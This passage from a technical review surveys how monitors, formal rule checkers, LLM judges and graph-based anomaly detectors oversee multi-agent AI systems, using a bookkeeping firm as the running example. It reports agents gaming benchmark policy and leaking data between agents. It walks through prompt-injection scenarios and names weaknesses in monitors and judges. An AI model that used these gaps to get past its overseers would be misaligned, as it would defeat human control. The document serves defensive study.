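The alignment contracts of David and colleagues check whether an action's target is in scope, whether the contract allows the action, whether the contract forbids it, whether it fits the remaining budget, and whether the data it discloses may go to that destination. Only the budget check uses earlier events. It could limit the total the firm's agents pay out if one monitor records all their payments.

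The disclosure check is less useful for the records rule. Each event must include a declaration of what type of data it sends and where, and the contract checks only that declaration. If the firm's software labels the email with the balance as routine correspondence, the email passes. David and colleagues note that any label that depends on history must be worked out before the event is checked. A dependency graph like FORGE's could supply such a label.

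Tether, the system that traces what commands do to files, labels both files and the agent's context. If an agent copies a confidential file, the copy gets the same label, and the rest of the agent's work is unaffected. If the agent reads the file, the label also applies to the agent's context and to anything it then writes. Labels on files would help with exchanges through a shared folder, since they stay in place whoever opens the file next. But Sistla and colleagues have so far applied Tether only to single agents and leave workflows with sub-agents to future work.

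The researchers tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. It blocked all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). These figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action. The rate of false alarms may be higher elsewhere, because the researchers had refined the policy on traces from the benchmarks until it no longer blocked too much harmless work.

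| System | Rule language | Memory of past events | Reach across agents | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Datalog with recursion | Graph of events and dependencies | Follows influence from one agent to the next | Denied actions never run, given complete mediation and faithful observation |
| AgentSpec | Trigger, condition, response | Whatever an engineer builds into a condition | Rules on one agent's actions | Each rule applies before the action it covers |
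| Progent | Allowed and forbidden tool calls | Current permissions, updated after each step | Guards each agent separately | Permissions can't grow without approval |
| Tether | Rules on labels and basic operations | Labels on files and on the agent's context | Single agents so far | Machine-checked proofs about the policy |
| Alignment contracts | Scope, permissions, budgets, disclosures | Running totals for budgets | Events name the agent, but nothing links them | Machine-checked proof that permitted actions comply |

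The proofs for Tether and the contracts provide stronger guarantees than testing could, but they apply to a model of the system. For example, the proofs about Tether's policy assume that the software correctly translates what a command did into the basic operations that the rules mention. In the researchers' tests of early versions, a hostile agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts because the tracing had gaps. The rate fell to zero after the researchers fixed those gaps. Every system in the table assumes, in some form, that it observes events accurately.

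### From a written policy to formal rules

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into rules a monitor can check. A monitor that applies those rules perfectly can still fail if the translation is wrong. The firm's records rule leaves unclear whether the bank is an outsider, and whether a customer is one when the letter is about that customer's own bill. FORGE would also label a monthly sales total as secret because it depends on every customer's record, though the firm may not have intended that.

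David and colleagues found a similar gap in their website-testing example, where the client's brief doesn't mention subdomains that lead to another company's servers. A human tester would ask the client or use common sense, but a formal rule gives an answer in every case, even one nobody has thought about.

Language models can do the translation, but their results need checking. On one benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Translating security rules is a different task, so these figures may not apply to it. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules for household robots. About 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards.

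Palumbo and colleagues tried to catch such errors with four checks on translations of the airline's policy:

- They split the policy into numbered requirements and made sure that each had a rule and each rule a requirement.
- A language model described every rule in plain words without access to the original, and they compared its description with the requirement.
- They used recorded runs to test assumptions about the system, such as which messages really come from the customer.
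- A language model judged the decisions in recorded runs from the written policy, and they revised the rules until the verdicts agreed or they had traced a disagreement to a mistake by the judge.

They produced five translations this way and tried each on three new tasks, five times per task. Agents completed 89% of the trials on average, compared with 100% under human-written rules. Two translations also reached 100%, while the worst reached 67%.

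Most of the failures had the same cause. The airline's policy lets a customer cancel on any of several grounds, one of which is having insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The translated rules required a covered reason for every cancellation. All four checks missed this, partly because the recorded runs contained three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy, so a rule that denied every cancellation matched the judge's verdict each time. The translator and the judge also ran on the same model, so a misreading they shared would have gone unnoticed.

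An operator is likely to notice a rule that is too strict because it stops work, but a missing condition is harder to find because everything keeps running. Tether offers one way to find missing conditions. Its benchmark policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, which are difficult to check by eye, so the researchers wrote seven short requirements, such as that secret data never leaves the local network, and proved that the policy always meets them. The firm could state its records rule as such a requirement and look for a proof or a counterexample, but it would still have to decide who counts as an outsider.

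Recorded examples are useful too, as long as they include actions the policy should allow. If the firm tested its payment rule only on fraudulent payments, a rule that blocked every payment would get a perfect score.

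## What happens when a rule turns on what a message means?

Suppose a wholesaler emails the bookkeeping firm to ask whether florists in the area pay on time. The records agent checks the customer files and tells the coordinator that the florist by the station has paid two months late since the spring. The writer includes this in its reply to the wholesaler. It gives no name, account number or balance, but anyone who knows the station will know which customer is meant. The reply therefore breaks the records rule, which forbids sending any customer record to an outsider.

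A search for customers' names and numbers finds nothing in this reply. FORGE's labels would mark it because it depends on a customer file, but they would also mark a polite refusal written from the same context. A monitor has to interpret the two replies to tell them apart.

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much interpretation adds to detection. They gave agents 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Each task came with private data but required only a small part of it. They then tested several detectors on 1,000 excerpts from recorded runs.

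| Detector | Leaks found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for planted markers | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Markers, plus patterns such as card numbers | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Language model that reads for meaning | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All of these together | 93.4% | 4.8% |

Markers and patterns scored low partly because many of the planted secrets were plain facts instead of numbers. The language model's false positive rate is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 6.2% in one place and 4.8% in another. But the gap between 18% and 93% is far too large for either problem to explain.

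The same study found private details in the messages between agents in 68.8% of runs, compared with 27.2% for final answers. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned an appointment confirmation with no leaked details. El Yagoubi and colleagues counted any detail the receiving agent didn't need as a leak, which is stricter than the firm's records rule.

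### Trained classifiers and language-model judges

The two main ways to automate this kind of reading are trained classifiers and language-model judges. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort texts into allowed and forbidden. A language-model judge receives the policy, the message and some context, and returns a verdict. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a classifier infers the policy from what the forbidden examples have in common, without being given the policy itself.

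Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and OpenAI found that those trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its judges. But the firm doesn't have thousands of letters labelled by whether they reveal a customer's identity, and it would have to retrain the classifier whenever it changed the rule. Classifiers also work poorly outside the subject they were trained on. LlamaGuard, a classifier for harmful content, caught 3.1% of the violations when *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a hospital's rules about which staff may see which data.

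With a judge, the firm could change the rule by editing a paragraph, but running the judge takes time and computing power. OpenAI says that in some recent launches its own judge and similar checks took up to 16% of all the computing power used. It therefore uses small classifiers to select the content the judge should check.

Judges also often make mistakes when they apply several policies at once. OpenAI tested this and counted a result as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger of OpenAI's two specialised judges was correct for 46.3% of inputs, and GPT-5 for 43.2%.

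Asking about one rule at a time is easier, but accuracy varies from rule to rule. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) scored auditing models by how reliably they ranked runs that broke a rule above runs that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One model scored 0.98 on a ban on booking flights but 0.69 on a ban on modifying shop orders. Ordinary code can check both bans from the log of completed actions, but code can also make mistakes. The benchmark's original labelling program matched some actions with the wrong results because most runs reused the identifiers that link actions to results.

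### Turning the policy into code

GuardAgent combines interpretation with exact checking. Its language model reads the safety rules and a record of what the agent did, writes a plan for checking the record against the rules, and turns the plan into a short program. Ordinary software then runs the program, and the result determines whether the agent may go ahead.

Xiang and colleagues compared GuardAgent with a judge that used the same model, GPT-4, but wrote no code. On 316 hospital requests, GuardAgent's verdict was right 98.7% of the time and the judge's 97.5%. They differed more in how well they identified the reasons for a refusal. GuardAgent identified all the forbidden data in 97.5% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 67.9% for the judge. In one case, a nurse's question required the diagnosis database, which nurses may not use. The judge added that database to the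 nurse's list of permitted ones, a mistake that a program looking up the list can't make.

The researchers also tried writing the rules into the hospital agent's own instructions. With GPT-4, the agent then correctly answered only 3.2% of the questions it was allowed to answer. The separate guard had no effect on the agent's answers to allowed questions.

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, do more of the work in advance. Their system works in four steps:

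1. A language model extracts individual rules from policy documents and writes each as a logical formula over yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has confirmed a deletion. It splits vague rules and merges duplicates.
2. When an agent proposes an action, the system retrieves only the rules for that type of action.
3. It settles each fact by searching the agent's history or asking a small model, and code checks the formulas.
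4. It combines the results, giving more weight to some rules than others, and blocks the action if the action makes compliance sufficiently less likely.

The weights are there because the language model may have extracted a rule wrongly. But they also mean that breaking a rule doesn't always lead to a block, whereas in FORGE a single denial is enough to cause one.

On Chen and colleagues' own benchmark of web agents under attack, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules, compared with 31.5% for GPT-4o when it was given the whole policy and asked directly. ShieldAgent took just over 30 seconds per run, about five times as long as GPT-4o. When ShieldAgent gave agents feedback as they worked, the share of successful tasks on the software platform GitLab that followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%.

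Either system would still need a model to decide whether "the florist by the station" in the letter identifies a customer, and only the logic applied after that decision would be exact.

### What judges missed in customer service

A judge may do well at spotting leaks in short excerpts and still fail to notice that an agent did something it shouldn't have. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench. The study covered 90 tasks with two agent models and four levels of protection, each repeated three times, which made 2,160 conversations. Im compared four ways of scoring them:

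- The benchmark's native scoring compares the final database with an answer key.
- A judge reads the conversation and the agent's tool calls.
- The same judge also receives the policy.
- A rule check compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

The judge in the main test, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. Nearly all the disagreement came from the judge passing 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed.

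Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy protected, and found 55 correct in every respect. The table includes stronger judges, all of which read the full conversations.

| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
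|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, without the policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, without the policy | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule check | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy made almost no difference to the weaker judges. It made the strongest one too strict to be useful as a gate. A newer model might do better, but the firm should test it on its own letters first.

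The rule check was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the answer key called for no change, and the rule check uses that same information. A working company has no answer key. Im suggests specifying in advance whether each type of request should lead to a change, but whether an airline should cancel a booking, for example, depends on the particular booking.

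The rule check also does not examine what the change was. The annotators found 53 conversations in which the agent's decision to change or not change the database was wrong, and the rule check caught 24. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The firm's invoice fraud is this kind of error, because the supplier's invoice was due for payment but the money went to the wrong account.

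A benchmark's own scoring can miss violations too. *Soteria* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which an agent received full credit after upgrading a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, a workaround the policy doesn't permit.

None of Im's four methods judged the agent's overall compliance with the policy better than answering "compliant" every time. This may be partly due to ambiguity in the policy. The two annotators agreed on compliance in only 74% of conversations, even after they had met to clarify the criterion. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found ambiguities affecting seven of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. When the benchmark's maintainers revised the tasks, they allowed a workaround in one task and refused it in another, although both depend on the same clause.

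Some evidence also favours judges. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives agents tasks with limits on which computers, accounts and operations they may use. A mechanical check looked for a secret that agents could obtain only by crossing those limits, and a judge flagged 331 runs as violations that the check had not caught. In 285 of them the agent never obtained the secret, for example because its request to a forbidden computer failed. To catch these mechanically, somebody would have to list every forbidden computer, alias and operation for each task.

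### Why one set of gates helped and another didn't

Im also tested gates, which check database changes before they take effect. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, nearly all of them in the airline tasks. The full set of gates did not significantly reduce this rate.

These gates used a language model, again GPT-4.1 mini, rather than fixed rules. The model approved or rejected each change after reading a shortened version of the conversation, which kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the order's status came at character 950, so the gate couldn't confirm it and rejected a legitimate request five times. In another, the shortened text no longer included the customer's login. Im traced only a few conversations this closely, so it isn't clear how much of the overall result this explains.

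*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) had found a clear benefit on the same airline tasks from four short programs that read the proposed change and the current database without using a language model. One program allowed a cancellation only if the fare, timing, insurance and flight status permitted it. Task success with GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second round with three times as many trials showed almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, task success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

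Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 changes, all correctly. A gate for baggage rules blocked 42, only two of them correctly. The firm would therefore have to check each gate separately.

The results most likely differ because the gates used different information. Reddy and colleagues' programs read the complete booking, while Im's gate read a conversation with parts missing. One study also measured task success, while the other measured forbidden changes. Im ran 150 conversations for each airline model and level of protection, compared with 250 and then 750 trials in the earlier study, so Im's study was less likely to detect a moderate effect. The studies also used different agent models and possibly different versions of the tasks. No experiment has separated these explanations.

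The results conflict less than they seem to. In the airline tasks with Im's smaller model, 11 forbidden changes occurred only without gates and four occurred only with them. This is consistent with the July result but isn't conclusive. Neither study found a benefit from gates in the shop tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden changes. A payment gate would likewise add little if the bank's software already rejected payments without an approval.

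Both studies used a single agent talking to a simulated customer, so they did not measure how well a gate would judge an order from one agent to another. Such an order can look legitimate because of who sent it.

### When the judge reads hostile text

The main objection to a language-model judge is that it can be misled in the same way as the agents it checks. If a stranger's email can make the mail reader follow an instruction, similar text might influence the judge.

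One approach is to restrict what the judge reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that decides whether a coding agent may carry out an action. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might use them to argue for a bad action, or the results of tool calls, where hostile text usually enters. Leaving these out also made the judge more accurate on actions that went beyond what the user asked for.

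The drawback is that the judge can't trace where information came from. Anthropic's judge can't distinguish a job number that an agent found in a search result from one the agent made up. At the bookkeeping firm, such a judge could not detect that the account number came from a stranger's email. A dependency graph like FORGE's could fill this gap by giving the judge the label "from outside" without the text of the email.

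When a coordinator delegates work to a helper agent, the helper receives the order where the user's message would normally be, so a judge that monitors only the helper treats every order as if it came from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the order when the coordinator delegates it, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. It also checks the helper's actions before the result goes back, in case the helper read something that compromised it, but this later check can only attach a warning.

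Restricting the judge's inputs can't fully protect the records rule, because the judge has to read the letter, which a compromised agent may have written. Giving the judge too little information can also cause problems, as Im's gates show.

Restricting a judge's verdict to yes or no can limit the damage from an attack, because the judge then can't pass the attacker's instructions to another agent. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) uses a more detailed verdict to check 1,709 calls from 114 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. The judge model has to name the type of violation and quote the policy clause and the evidence, and code confirms that the quoted text exists. This catches clauses the model has invented, but not real clauses it has misapplied.

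A second check helps only if it can correct the errors of the first. Anthropic's judge makes a quick decision on each action, then reasons at length about those it has flagged. On 10,000 real actions, the second stage cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it never reviews actions the first stage allowed, and it clears some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. On 52 real actions that had gone too far, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

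Both stages also use the same model and the same input, so text that misleads one may well mislead the other. Using a different model for one stage is better, but the two models' mistakes are still not fully independent. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared three judges using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given the judges' individual error rates, independent mistakes would have produced a kappa of about 0.77. The measured values were 0.82 to 0.87, which suggests the judges tended to fail on the same excerpts.

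A person isn't always a better second check either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among their routine approvals. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests, while Anthropic's judge blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. In a separate test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded with the judge switched on. This is weak evidence that the judge helped, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

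The strongest response is to use code instead of the judge for every decision that code can make. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, a customer lies about the circumstances of a booking to get a cancellation. The agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The cancellation gate takes its facts from the database, so its decision doesn't depend on how convincing the customer is.

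### Dividing the firm's policy

A firm can write a rule as code if compliance depends only on facts that its software records reliably, such as senders, approvals and account numbers. The rule needs judgement if two people with all those facts could still disagree because they read a sentence differently. Most written rules contain both kinds of requirement, so the firm should divide them clause by clause.

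| Rule | What code decides | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mail rule | Whether the mail reader wrote to anyone except the coordinator | Nothing |
| Payment rule | Whether an approval names this amount and account, and whether the account is in the supplier file | Whether a supplier has really changed banks, which a person should confirm by contacting the supplier |
| Records rule | Whether a letter goes outside, depends on a customer file, or contains a customer's name or number | Whether the wording of the remaining letters reveals a customer's details |
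| Separation rule | Whether one client's team has used anything the other has written | Nothing, because even a harmless message is forbidden |

Only the records rule needs a judge for routine work. Code would block any letter that contains a customer's name or number and release any letter that doesn't depend on a customer file. The judge would read the rest, including the reply about the florist. For each letter, it would also need the rule, the recipient and the customer details that the letter might reveal, but not the wholesaler's email.

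The judge should be able to hold a letter, but never to override a refusal by the code or replace a missing approval. An attacker who misled the judge could then get a paraphrase past the records rule, but could not get a payment sent to a new account.

Even without an attacker, a judge as accurate as the one in AgentLeak would miss about one leak in 14. The fixed templates for routine letters and the fresh context for each job suggested earlier would also leave fewer letters for the judge to read.

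## How can a compromised agent be recognised by its behaviour?

Suppose a prompt injection in a stranger's email gets into the mail reader's saved notes and affects every later job. The mail reader now leaves one supplier's reminders out of its summaries and describes another supplier's invoices as urgent. It still writes only to the coordinator, and it never opens a customer record or makes a payment. It breaks none of the firm's four rules, and a judge reading any one of its summaries would find nothing wrong.

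A compromised agent is one that follows an attacker's instructions or has otherwise stopped acting for its operator. A monitor may be able to recognise it by comparing its behaviour with its own past behaviour or with that of the agents around it. This approach doesn't require anyone to write a rule for the particular attack, but unusual behaviour is only grounds for suspicion and often has an innocent explanation.

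### Signs that an agent has changed

| Sign | Example in the firm | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New correspondent | The mail reader writes to the payments agent | An engineer has changed the workflow |
| Changed message rate | The mail reader sends 90 messages in a day instead of 40 | It is the end of the quarter |
| Content off the task | A summary of a delivery note discusses bank details | The delivery note mentioned them |
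| Instructions passed on word for word | A sentence from an outsider's email reappears in an order to the payments agent | The coordinator is quoting a client's request |

A monitor can check for new correspondents and changes in message rate using only the sender, recipient and time of each message. Ordinary software can also find copied instructions by comparing an agent's messages with the text it recently read. But agents reword most of what they pass on, so finding no copied text is only weak evidence that an agent isn't passing on instructions. Content that no longer relates to the task is the hardest sign to check because the monitor has to compare the meaning of the messages with the task.

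AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* adds other signs, including instructions from an unexpected source, agents that keep calling one another in a loop, and an agent that uses a service for the first time or at an unusual hour.

### Building a baseline

To recognise a change in behaviour, the monitor needs a baseline of normal behaviour for comparison. AWS recommends measuring five things for each workflow: how many messages the agents exchange, how often the workflow runs, how long agents take to respond, how many errors occur between each pair of agents, and changes in which agents communicate with each other. The operator collects these figures during normal operation, and statistical software then looks for deviations. AWS warns that without a baseline, the software will either raise too many false alarms or miss real problems.

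Suppose the mail reader sends the coordinator an average of 40 messages a day, with a standard deviation of 6. If the firm sets the alarm at three standard deviations above the average, it will go off at 58 messages. The alarm would catch the day with 90 messages, but it would also go off on a busy quarter-end day with 65. The firm could keep a separate baseline for quarter-ends, but it would have only four quarter-ends a year to base it on.

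The map of correspondents is easier because the firm doesn't have to learn it from data. The firm designed the team and already knows who should write to whom, so a message between any other pair is worth an alert. A learned baseline is also weaker if the mail reader was already compromised while the firm collected its figures, because the baseline then includes the attack as normal behaviour.

Counts and maps also miss the invoice fraud described earlier, because every message went to its usual recipient at a normal time. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) makes the same point about tool calls in general, where attacks mostly change the content and leave the traffic records looking normal. A detector therefore has to use the content as well.

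### Messages as vectors, agents as a graph

Several recent detectors represent a team of agents as a graph. Each agent is a node, and the messages between two agents form an edge. A small language model, usually SentenceBERT, converts each message into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. Software can then measure how alike two messages are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

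sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, use this representation to find compromised agents without any examples of real attacks. Their system works as follows:

1. SentenceBERT converts each agent's latest output into a vector.
2. The system joins three vectors end to end: the agent's own, the average of its neighbours' and the average of the whole group.
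3. A small neural network turns the joined vector into a new one, *z*.
4. To train the network, the researchers record normal runs and add random noise to the vectors of some agents. The network learns to give the unaltered agents similar values of *z* and to keep the altered ones apart from them.
5. In use, the system adds no noise. It scores each of the *N* agents by its average similarity to the group, with the sign reversed: *s*ᵢ = −(1/*N*) Σⱼ sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ).
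6. It cuts off the agents with the highest scores, so the others no longer receive their messages.

Suppose five agents, A to E, discuss whether to pay an invoice. They form a chain in which each agent reads its neighbours' messages. Each message's vector has two numbers, which measure how much the message concerns checking the invoice and how much it concerns urgency. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with such a simple meaning. E is compromised and presses for immediate payment. D is honest but mentions the deadline.

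| Agent | Own vector | Neighbours' average | Group average | Average similarity to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | 0.89 |
| B | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | 0.89 |
| C | (4, 0) | (3.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) | 0.89 |
| D | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | 0.87 |
| E | (0, 4) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.68 |

The example skips the neural network and compares the joined vectors directly. A's is (4, 0, 4, 0, 3, 1) and E's is (0, 4, 3, 1, 3, 1). Their dot product is 22 and their lengths are about 6.48 and 6, so their similarity is 22 / 38.9, or 0.57. The same calculation for every pair gives the averages in the last column, which include each agent's similarity of 1 to itself. E has the lowest average similarity and therefore the highest score, −0.68. A system that cuts off one agent would correctly remove E, but one that always cuts off two would also remove D.

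### How well BlindGuard worked

Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on groups of eight agents, three of them compromised, that exchanged messages for three rounds. They connected the agents in a chain, tree, star or random network. In most tests the agents answered quiz or maths questions, and the compromised ones had instructions or false memories that led them to spread wrong answers. Other tests used misleading tool results. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

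The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen compromised agent above a randomly chosen honest one, where guessing gives 50%. BlindGuard averaged 79% over the 24 combinations of attack and agent arrangement, ranging from 60% on maths questions with agents arranged in a tree to 94% on tool attacks with agents arranged in a star.

An AUC doesn't tell an operator how many honest agents the system will cut off, but the design of the test makes it possible to estimate this. BlindGuard always flagged three agents, and exactly three were compromised, so for every attacker it missed it flagged an honest agent instead. For yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is the average of the share of attackers flagged and the share of honest agents left alone. If BlindGuard missed *m* of the three attackers on average, then:

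AUC = ½ [(1 − *m*/3) + (1 − *m*/5)] = 1 − 4*m*/15

Miao and colleagues appear to have calculated the AUC from these verdicts. If so, an AUC of 79% means BlindGuard caught about three quarters of the attackers and flagged about 15% of the honest agents.

BlindGuard reduced the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers. In one test with quiz questions and agents in a chain, the share after three rounds was 42% without a defence and 24% with BlindGuard. In larger groups under a memory attack, BlindGuard reduced the share from 30% to 6% with 20 agents and from 21% to 4% with 50.

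The neural network contributed less than its place in the design suggests. When the researchers removed it and compared the SentenceBERT vectors directly, the AUC for memory attacks fell by less than five percentage points in every arrangement. For prompt injection, the change ranged from a 20-point loss to a three-point gain. Much of what BlindGuard detects is therefore messages that don't resemble the others, as in the five-agent example.

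Honest agents can also write messages that look suspicious. On a quiz question about the chance that a boy would have to hand in his homework, Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard could flag an honest agent for laying out its calculation differently or adding an assumption of its own. An accountant who is the only one to question an invoice would look suspicious for the same reason. BlindGuard could also miss a compromised agent that stayed on the subject and raised plausible doubts.

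The researchers checked whether cutting off honest agents did harm when there was no attack. The groups' accuracy barely changed, and the largest drop was from 90% to 88.3%. But every agent in these groups answered the same question, so the others could make up for one that was cut off. The bookkeeping firm has only one payments agent per client, and if the monitor cuts it off, that client's payments don't go out.

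In one star-shaped group, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest agent at the centre. This happened to stop the attack, because every message had to pass through that agent. The firm's coordinator is also at the centre of its group, so removing it would stop all the team's work as well as an attack.

### Labelled attacks and single words

BlindGuard builds on *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which learns from recorded attacks. People label which agents in each recording were compromised. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates each agent's vector using its neighbours' vectors and the messages between them, and estimates the probability that the agent is compromised. G-Safeguard blocks outgoing messages from agents it classifies as risky.

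Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on groups of agents that ran GPT-4o-mini and tested it on groups that used five different models. It also worked on much larger groups than the eight-agent ones it had trained on. With 65 agents, it cut the share that behaved maliciously or wrongly after three rounds from 51% to 12%. However, it made matters worse when groups running Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks. It raised the share from 21% to 29% when the agents were arranged in a chain, and also raised it in the other three arrangements.

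Both systems compress each message into one vector, which can hide a harmful phrase in a long, otherwise normal message. XG-Guard, the system presented in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), therefore scores individual words as well as whole messages. It compares each message and each word with the average of the current conversation. It trains only on normal runs, where it learns to match agents to their own conversation rather than another.

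The word scores also show an investigator which words raised suspicion. XG-Guard highlighted phrases such as "find the personal details", though it sometimes highlighted punctuation marks. The two kinds of score need to be combined carefully, because when Pan and colleagues simply averaged them, the AUC for tool attacks in a tree fell from 99.6% to 48%, which is no better than guessing.

They tested all three systems under nearly the same conditions that Miao and colleagues used. The table gives averages over the 24 combinations. The last two columns are estimates from the formula above, again assuming that the AUC comes from verdicts on three suspects in a group of eight.

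| Detector | Training data | Average AUC | Lowest and highest AUC | Attackers caught | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | Normal runs with added noise | 78% | 56% and 94% | 73% | 16% |
| XG-Guard | Normal runs | 95% | 87% and 99.6% | 94% | 3% |
| G-Safeguard | Labelled attacks | 99% | 95% and 100% | 98% | 1% |

G-Safeguard's lead depends on having been trained on the kind of attack it faces. Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt injections and tested it on false memories. Its AUC was between 60% and 64%, compared with 94% to 96% after training on false memories. BlindGuard scored 73% to 79% on the same test. This result matters more to the firm than the averages in the table, because the firm can't collect labelled examples of an attack that nobody has tried yet.

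### Rebuilding the graph

Another way to find an anomaly is to compress a description of the team's activity and try to rebuild it. A neural network trained to do this on normal activity will make larger errors when something unusual happens. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou and Wang, 2025) applies this idea to a series of graphs, one for each moment in a conversation, and treats badly rebuilt agents and messages as suspect. It mainly addresses the spread of errors and invented facts, whether or not an attacker started them. Later comparisons by Pan and colleagues and by SAIGuard's developers did not include GUARDIAN, so it is hard to rank against the other systems.

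*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reconstruction to check each message before it is delivered. The other graph detectors respond only after an agent has produced a suspicious output, by which time it may already have sent confidential data through a tool. SAIGuard adds the undelivered message to a simulated copy of the graph. A neural network estimates how the message would affect the recipient, its neighbours and the whole team, without running the agents' language models. A second network then reconstructs the resulting state. If the reconstruction error for any agent or for the whole team is too large, SAIGuard blocks a message from outside the team, or discards an internal one and asks the sender to rewrite it.

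An attack that barely changes any single agent's state can still be visible in the combined state of the team. In a pilot test, Shi and colleagues attacked one of six agents through a tool and compared the run with a normal one. No agent's state differed by more than 3%, but the combined state differed by 52%.

SAIGuard does not flag a fixed number of suspects. It sets its threshold from the errors it made on harmless runs:

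threshold = *m* + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

Here *m* is the median error and MAD is the median distance of the errors from *m*. If the harmless errors are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7, then *m* is 2, MAD is 1 and the threshold is about 6.4. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be about 9, because the 7 would raise it. SAIGuard raised more false alarms when the multiplier was well below 3 and missed more attacks when it was well above 3.

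The tests again used eight agents and mostly GPT-4o-mini, with three attacks in each group. The four types of attack were prompt injections, misleading tools, false memories and messages altered on the way. The table shows averages over all four types and four arrangements.

| Defence | Agents misled or acting maliciously | Tasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 63.8% |
| BlindGuard | 20.3% | 76.1% |
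| G-Safeguard | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| XG-Guard | 16.5% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 5.4% | 89.8% |

In the false-memory tests, SAIGuard flagged 99.0% of the harmful messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were harmful. If three in eight messages were harmful, as the set-up suggests, it flagged about 1% of the harmless messages.

The older systems did much worse in Shi and colleagues' tests than in their own developers' tests. Pan and colleagues found that XG-Guard reduced the share of agents misled by false memories from 22% to 4%, averaged over the four arrangements. In Shi and colleagues' tests, which used the same source of attacks and the same default model, the share fell only from 51% to 39%. The gap shows that results depend heavily on details of the set-up, so the firm shouldn't expect any of these figures to hold for its own team.

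### Checking the graph with language models

SentinelAgent, a system that He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, describe, also draws a graph but relies on language models instead of vectors. It makes three kinds of check:

- For a node, it asks whether an agent or tool has behaved in keeping with its role.
- For an edge, it looks for signs such as a prompt injection in the message.
- For a path, it compares the sequence of steps with a library of possible attack routes, which a language model drafts and security experts revise.

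If a path matches the library but every node and edge on it looks normal, the system checks them again with stricter settings. If it still finds nothing, it passes the case to a person.

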